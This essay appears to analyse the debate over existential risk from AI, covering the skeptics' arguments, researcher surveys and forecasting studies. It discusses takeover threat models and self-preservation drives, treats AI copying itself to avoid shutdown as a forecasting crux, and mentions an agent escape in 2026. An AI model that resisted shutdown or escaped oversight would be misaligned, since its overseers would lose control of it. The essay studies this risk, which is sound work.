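Mitchell told The Hub that AI could magnify disinformation in a polarized society, worsen biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this was existential. She also rejected the scenario in which people gradually hand over decisions because machines make them better. She said humans are a big part of how AI works, and she saw no sign of that ending in the near future. She was "very optimistic" that governments would regulate AI well, so her confidence depends partly on regulation, some of which Ng and LeCun have opposed.

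Marcus concedes the most. In a June 2023 interview with AFP, he described a scenario in which people use AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted that he had signed the letter calling for a pause but not the extinction statement. He asked why anyone who really believed in existential risk would work on AI. That is a fair question for Altman or Amodei, who run AI companies, but someone who believes in the risk, such as Tegmark, could ask it too.

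Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He granted that machines will presumably become superintelligent and that some people at the leading companies sincerely fear extinction. This undercuts the charge, which Ng repeated a week later, that the industry stokes these fears for publicity. But a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would still have to kill every human, and Marcus had never seen a proponent explain that step with any sophistication. He thought the best attempt was Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but found it unconvincing. He also complained that people who predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

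This is a good objection to the forecast in his title, that everyone will be dead by 2030, but a much weaker one to the earlier steps of the risk argument. Marcus doubts that machines will try to take over, but only "at present" or "anytime soon". In another essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that society should work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, October 2026) reports his warning that AI will cost lives and that companies cannot regulate themselves. Although he is skeptical about extinction in the near future, his views on what people should do now are close to those of the risk argument's proponents.

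### From serious harm to existential risk

A proponent could argue that anyone who grants catastrophic misuse or extreme concentration of power has already granted much of the existential case. Existential risk is not limited to extinction, so a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would qualify even if it killed nobody. The argument needs five premises:

1. AI could give a small group the means to kill much of humanity or to rule it.
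2. The chance that some group will use those means successfully is more than negligible.
3. That chance is much higher than it would be without AI.
4. The damage would be permanent.
5. Work done now would reduce the risk enough to deserve priority over other problems.

A skeptic can concede serious harms from AI and reject any of these claims without contradiction. Mitchell rejects the first and third because she doubts that AI gives people a new way to destroy humanity. LeCun rejects the second because he expects well-funded defenders to win. Ng could reject the fifth by arguing that the same effort would save more lives in medicine.

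Marcus could refuse the fourth. Suppose that someone sees a 5 percent chance of AI setting off a nuclear war this century, and a 1 in 500 chance that such a war would end humanity's prospects for good. The existential risk is then

0.05 × 0.002 = 1 in 10,000.

A person can have excellent reasons to prevent a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people and still think that the existential risk is small.

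The fourth premise is harder to reject when applied to concentrated power. Dictatorships have usually ended when the ruler died, when soldiers and officials changed sides, or when a foreign army won. A ruler with obedient machines would need fewer soldiers and officials, and so would have less to fear from their disloyalty. LeCun expects engineers to build obedient machines. If he is right, AI is less likely to rebel, but a lasting dictatorship may become more likely unless many people have such machines.

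A skeptic who accepts all five premises concedes only part of the proponents' case. None of the premises involves an AI system with goals of its own, so the skeptic can still reject instrumental convergence. Someone who fears dictators may also want different policies from someone who fears AI systems themselves.

### Open models and concentrated power

In a keynote speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York in June 2026, LeCun predicted that AI would soon mediate all of people's contact with digital information. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, quotes him as saying that control by a few companies in the United States and China would be "very dangerous" for cultural diversity, democracy and human rights. LeCun proposed open AI platforms as the remedy.

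Most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone, so he proposed Project Tapestry, in which they would train one together. Each partner would train the model on its own cultural material and share only the parameters, the numbers a model learns, so no country would have to hand over its data. The project would combine these parameters into one global model.

Bengio starts from the same fear, but he would restrict access to the most capable models and put their development in international hands.

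A simple model shows how the same fear can lead to both conclusions. Suppose that *n* independent groups have a powerful AI system, and that each has a small chance *a* of causing a catastrophe with it. Suppose also that the chance of one group seizing lasting power is *b*/*n*, because rivals keep one another in check. The total risk is roughly

*na* + *b*/*n*,

which is lowest when *n* = √(*b*/*a*). With *b* at 10 percent and *a* at one in a billion, the safest number of groups is 10,000, which favors LeCun's wide access. If more capable models raise *a* to 1 in 100,000, the safest number drops to 100, which favors Bengio's restrictions. This fits Bengio's view that openness becomes riskier as models improve.

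LeCun could reply that *a* falls as *n* grows, because more defenders also have the technology. His case depends heavily on that reply, since nobody can hold *n* at 10,000 after releasing a model that anyone can download.

Open models may also spread power less than LeCun hopes. A country that downloads a free model still needs chips and data centers to run it. In July 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favor of open models, and more than 270 had signed by August 3. Four days after the first letter appeared, employees of leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced AI. It drew over 1,300 signatures.

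Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that these two letters point toward the same future. Open models would embed AI throughout the economy, while a managed slowdown could make a few companies indispensable to writing the rules. Ng has long made a similar complaint about licenses, but Scott's criticism applies equally to the policy Ng and LeCun prefer.

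LeCun's proposal to open the most capable models also makes it harder for him to treat concentrated power as a moderate problem, because openness makes sense only if control by a few companies is worse than the misuse that openness allows. The worse he makes such control sound, the closer he comes to describing an existential risk. Faisal reported that in November 2026 LeCun likened Amodei's position to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. The Ottomans began to allow such printing in the 1720s, so even on this analogy the harm could last for centuries without being permanent.

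### The distraction argument

Mitchell's version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harms AI is doing now and gives people a false picture of the technology. Stories about machines with plans of their own, such as the one about GPT-4 hiring a worker, hide the people who operate the machines. She told The Hub that extinction scenarios can harm the way people think about AI and could even keep humanity from getting some of AI's benefits.

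In his June 2023 letter, Ng cited two allies. The linguist Emily Bender considers talk of doom a distraction from discrimination, surveillance, data theft, labor exploitation and the pollution of the information ecosystem. The journalist Matteo Wong called such talk "a decoy". Ng suggested that time spent on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself leaves regulators less time for privacy, transparency or antitrust rules.

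In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harms or a benefit, and then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

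This is good evidence against the idea that extinction warnings make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't answer Ng's point about regulators, because a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, even though people can worry about many things at once. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage.

Regulators' attention to AI can grow, however. If extinction takes up a share *s* of that attention, and the warnings increase the total by a fraction *g*, present harms receive more attention than before whenever

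(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) > 1.

If *s* is 20 percent, the warnings need to increase the total by more than 25 percent. Nobody seems to have measured either quantity. The European Union's AI Act at least shows that legislators can address both kinds of risk together. According to Constantin, one paragraph of the act lists disinformation, cyberattacks and help with making weapons alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. But officials still have to decide which to work on first.

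Marcus argues instead that the warnings have strengthened the companies they were about. He wrote in September 2026 that investors "toss in billions more" whenever somebody screams that AI will kill everyone. In his earlier essay, he argued that such hype helped persuade the US government that LLMs were vital to the nation, and so encouraged it to use unreliable systems in war. This might have happened, but AI companies also advertise how powerful their products are, and Marcus does not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the advertising. He also feared that people who had heard too many false alarms would ignore a real one, a concern that a proponent could easily share.

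The skeptics disagree about whether warnings are good for business. Mitchell called it "great marketing" to say that your AI could destroy humanity, whereas LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be right, since the same claim may attract investors and frighten the public. LeCun mainly objects to the fear, and told Axios that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. That is a good reason to word warnings carefully, though true warnings could depress students too.

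### Statements and research in common

The two sides have sometimes acted together. In 2015, LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed an open letter from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The letter called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Supporting the ban did not require the signatories to agree on whether AI would ever have goals of its own.

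Of the skeptics, Marcus has collaborated the most with proponents. He and Bengio both signed the 2023 pause letter, and in 2025 they co-wrote "A Definition of AGI" with Tegmark and the head of the Center for AI Safety, among others. The paper defines human-level AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for ten broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. One disagreement between Marcus and the proponents is how close human-level AI is. A shared test can help settle that, though it cannot show whether such AI would be dangerous.

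Researchers who agree about AI's harms agree less reliably about laws. Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that the world needed a national or international agency to govern AI, which Altman also backed, according to Terra Daily. In 2024 Marcus supported California's SB 1047, as did Bengio and Hinton, while Ng and LeCun opposed it, so views about extinction do not fully predict who will support a safety law. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but that Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the leading companies is "plausible". Someone who distrusts the companies that much has a reason to support regulating them, regardless of the odds of extinction.

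Containment would be an obvious subject for a joint proposal. LeCun told Forlini that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The Batch recommends isolated test environments, passwords that expire quickly and monitoring for suspicious activity. Bengio has asked for safety standards since 2023. LeCun, Ng and Bengio could all support a minimum standard for testing AI agents without changing their minds about extinction, but they do not appear to have proposed one together.

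## Surveys and interviews of machine learning researchers

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell are well known partly because they disagree with Hinton and Bengio, so they may not be typical of the thousands of researchers who rarely discuss extinction in public. Surveys suggest that extinction is the main worry for few of those researchers, but that the typical one considers it far more likely than LeCun or Ng does.

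### Field's survey of beliefs

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, February 2025) reports 111 people's answers to nine statements about AI risk. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. The list also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

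Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
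| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
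| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were probably only seven of them, since each of their averages is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7 rounded, for example).

Field found that beliefs about AI tend to cluster into two groups. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Ng fits the first description closely. LeCun fits it less well because he wants to build machines that pursue goals, although he expects to control them.

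These are tendencies, and perhaps few people fit either description exactly. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, so one belief may explain as little as 6 percent of the variation in the other. At least 20 percent of people must also have held beliefs from both sets, since 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). These two beliefs are consistent with each other; Ng, for example, considers fears of extinction overblown but still wants more research on bioweapons.

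### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. According to the abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the paper's own table contradicts this. It shows that 21 percent knew the term fairly well or well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37 percent had heard of the term, and the true figure is higher because some of the 63 percent had too.

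People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence predicts. And 43 percent were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, though nearly everyone who trains a neural network does some version of this.

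Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. With 111 respondents, the correlation's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.40.

The seven or so safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation by themselves, since their job requires them to know the term and they chose the job because they were worried. Suppose that they made up 8 percent of the sample and averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1.1. They also scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the "overstated" statement. Even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents, the correlation across the whole sample would be about

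−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × 1.7) / (1.33 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19,

where 1.33 is a rough estimate of the standard deviation of familiarity, and 1.19 is the standard deviation that Field reports for the belief.

Concern could also be the cause of familiarity rather than its result, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field noticed that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, and a skeptic could just as well conclude that ignorance of machine learning causes worry. Unfamiliarity also can't explain LeCun's skepticism, since he debated instrumental convergence at length in 2019.

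### A test of four short texts

Field also tested whether reading changes researchers' minds. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt from Russell on alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning about several technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future
- a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it does not mention AGI or extinction

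Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Only 87 people completed both ratings, or about 22 per text. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but the change was not statistically significant. They rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

So small a test could have detected only a very large effect. Answers to the "overstated" statement had a standard deviation of 1.19. If each person's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.7, the changes have a standard deviation of 1.19 × √(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92. The difference between two groups of 22 then has a standard error of

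0.92 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.28.

The test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 times the standard error, or nearly 0.8 points. An effect that large would require roughly four readers in five to move a full step, such as from "agree" to "neutral". Moving one reader in five by a step would be impressive for a text that takes five minutes to read, but the test would detect that effect only about one time in nine.

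Field thinks the small changes support the idea that researchers hold robust worldviews. That may be true, but this test would probably have given the same result even if the texts had been moderately persuasive.

### Gates's interviews

Longer conversations may be more persuasive. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Field later drew the nine statements from 42 of these interviews.

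Gates asked the researchers about two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid shutdown. The researchers were split on both. Those who rejected the second mostly said that designers would not give an AI such an objective, or that people or other AI systems would oversee it. LeCun gave Russell much the same answers in 2019, so his objections are common.

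Five or six months later, 51 percent of respondents to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. But there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" does not necessarily mean greater concern. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their minds about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would fall from 41 to 25 percent.

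Some people also revised their forecasts. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen gave a date for it in the same conversation. People who accepted an argument did not necessarily act on it. Only 13 of the 55 people who discussed working on alignment were potentially interested, and others said it wasn't their problem or they had different skills.

### The AI Impacts surveys

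In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from six leading conferences and journals. It received answers from 2,778 of them, or 15 percent of those contacted, compared with 17 percent in 2022. The main question was what probability they put on future progress in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents received one of two variants instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the survey, and an earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results.

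| Event, in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the groups are comparable. The wording evidently affected the answers, so the 5 percent figure is not a precise measurement.

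ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys. The median answer to the main extinction question stayed at 5 percent. On a separate question about the long-run effects of such AI, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. The field as a whole shortened its timeline without becoming more worried, unlike Bengio, who became much more worried when he shortened his.

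Researchers' forecasts also deserve some caution. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and AI agents solved one in 2026. They seem to have underestimated the speed of progress, but this is weak evidence about whether they underestimated the danger.

Critics have questioned who answers these surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, guessed that junior people were more likely to reply.

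The data partly support that guess, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as researchers in general. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. Worried people may also have been keener to take part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

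### Newer surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) object to asking researchers for such probabilities because they think it hides the diversity of researchers' views. In June and July 2024 they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4 percent concerned alignment and control. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for just 10.6 percent.

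This result is compatible with the 5 percent median, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey about worries had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. They invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the number invited.

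*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction could agree with every rating.

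Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, ten times the researchers' figure.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the 2023 results remain the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still compares the answers of 241 LLMs with the 2023 results. Those results predate the AI advances and security incidents of 2026.

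### Where LeCun, Ng and Mitchell fall

LeCun's and Ng's estimates of the probability of catastrophe are among the lowest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's as below 0.01 percent, at least 500 times lower than the median researcher's. Field cites a 2023 post that gives a looser bound of below 1 percent. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is 500,000 times lower than the median, but it covers only extinction within one century. In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Mitchell's view is harder to place because her phrase "very unlikely" could mean 1 percent or one in a million.

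Their doubts about current methods are much more typical. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents thought existing paradigms could produce it. Both results predate the advances of 2026, so opinion may have shifted.

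Whether Ng's "many decades" is later than researchers' forecasts depends on the survey question. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, which is sooner than Ng expects. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date for an even chance was 2116.

The three also have similar worries to their colleagues. Misinformation, which concerns Mitchell, made up 8.8 percent of the answers in the 2024 survey, and jobs, which concern Ng, made up 7.1 percent. Hype about AI, at 5.1 percent, also worried more researchers than existential risk did. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, as LeCun does.

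## Structured forecasting exercises between skeptics and proponents

Surveys record what researchers believe but rarely test what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out in two studies in 2022 and 2023. It paid people who disagreed about AI risk to argue with each other for months. Neither study had a comparison group that didn't argue, but the two are the closest thing so far to a controlled test of long, good-faith argument on the subject.

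### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurately predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

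*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. The experts' figure is not far from the median in surveys of machine learning researchers. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views".

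Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would soon learn who was right. They point out that the strongest proponents made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The second finding is stronger evidence of this bias, because a proponent can explain the first by saying that the danger lies in the distant future.

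Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One waited more than a week for replies from a team of "mostly anonymous usernames", and another wanted calls instead of comment threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

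The institute also surveyed the public. People's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts. Still, Ng's "one in 10 million" and a survey answer of 5 percent may differ partly because one is given as odds and the other as a percentage.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven proponents

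The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what would resolve their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

The 11 skeptics had each put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 proponents, labeled "concerned" in the study, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended or approved these proponents.

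The exercise ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median proponent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where one person from each side had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organizations such as DeepMind.

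Every participant estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Proponents | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of the proponents' five-point drop seems to have come from the skeptics' arguments. Of the six proponents who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, which the study's definition did not count. That person may have been no less worried about existential risk in the wider sense.

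The groups also disagreed when the question included catastrophes that left survivors. The median proponent gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1 percent.

### How to measure a crux

After the Munk Debate, Byrnes had guessed which questions were cruxes for LeCun and Mitchell. Participants in the collaboration had to put numbers on theirs. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was, and then how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the estimate for the case where it didn't happen from the identity

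P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event).

Suppose a proponent and a skeptic are forecasting whether testers will catch an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown. The proponent puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, gives the event a 50 percent chance, and would move to 30 percent if it happened. A forecaster's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they would hold afterward, so the proponent must move to 10 percent if it doesn't happen. The skeptic puts the risk at 1 percent, gives the event a 10 percent chance, and would move to 5.5 percent if it happened and 0.5 percent if it didn't.

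The two are now 19 points apart. They will be 24.5 points apart if the event happens and 9.5 if it doesn't. To weight these outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts of the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 combine to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The expected gap is

0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 13.25 points,

so this crux would resolve 5.75/19, or about 30 percent, of the disagreement.

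If the event happens, the skeptic and the proponent both become more worried, and they disagree more than before. The event probably won't happen, in which case the gap shrinks because the proponent, having been too pessimistic, moves toward the skeptic. The proponent thinks the event is more likely than the skeptic does, and so expects less agreement. If the event has a 50 percent chance, the expected gap is 17 points.

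### The best cruxes

None of the real cruxes came close to 30 percent. The best crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of a skeptic and a proponent, learning the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale; the simpler method above gives about 4.6 percent.

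The median skeptic gave METR a 1 percent chance of reaching that conclusion, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if it did. The median proponent gave it a 25 percent chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 to about 23 percent if METR did not reach that conclusion. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The OpenAI agents' escape in 2026 does not settle it by itself, because the question requires all three abilities.

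Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the proponents trusted five named alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than simply defer to their peers. But if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median skeptic's estimate would not change. For the median pair, the question about the researchers was likely to widen the gap by about 10 percent.

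Some widely discussed developments would not have changed the median estimate in either group. These were faster American economic growth, a law requiring tests of AI systems before release, and four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the idea that LeCun and Russell had argued about. One proponent thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and one skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Both groups cared more about whether a system could actually stop people from switching it off.

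The numbers are small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. Several events together might also change people's estimates much more than any single event, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

### Four explanations for the remaining gap

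Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The first was that participants had not engaged enough, lacked expertise or misunderstood each other. They found evidence against this, because each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did. They call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it compelling, and some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them. Only the skeptics had the extra reading and the sessions with specialists, so the study was also a better test of whether skeptics would change their minds than of whether proponents would.

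The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did, but the small effect of the cruxes shows that these differences account for little of the gap.

The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term, received more support. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with skeptics putting the chance at 90 percent and proponents at 88 percent. But the median proponent expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic's date was 2450. Skeptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

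The groups also gave more similar answers about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Proponents' median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

So a skeptic about this century may be fairly pessimistic about the next ten centuries. But skeptics and proponents agree less than the last row suggests, because two people can give the same total while one fears extinction and the other fears misery. Nobody has shown that people can forecast such outcomes over 1,000 years.

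The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews, which affect more than their opinions about AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while proponents thought that many things must go right for it to survive. If five independent steps each have a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. A skeptic who lists five such steps to extinction therefore gets about a 3 percent chance of extinction, while a proponent who lists five such steps to survival gets about a 97 percent chance of extinction. One proponent called these ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Ng's calculation for the Senate is an example of default-success reasoning.

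Rosenberg and colleagues wrote only that the groups "seem to have" differences in worldview, which the researchers noticed in the discussions but did not test. "Worldview" may also be little more than a name for whatever disagreement the other explanations don't account for. To show that worldview causes the disagreement, researchers would need to find the same split among the same people on subjects other than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this as future work.

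### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

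| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because the same general advance in language models underlies all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true figure is probably closer to the ratio for a single row, which is between 2 and 4.

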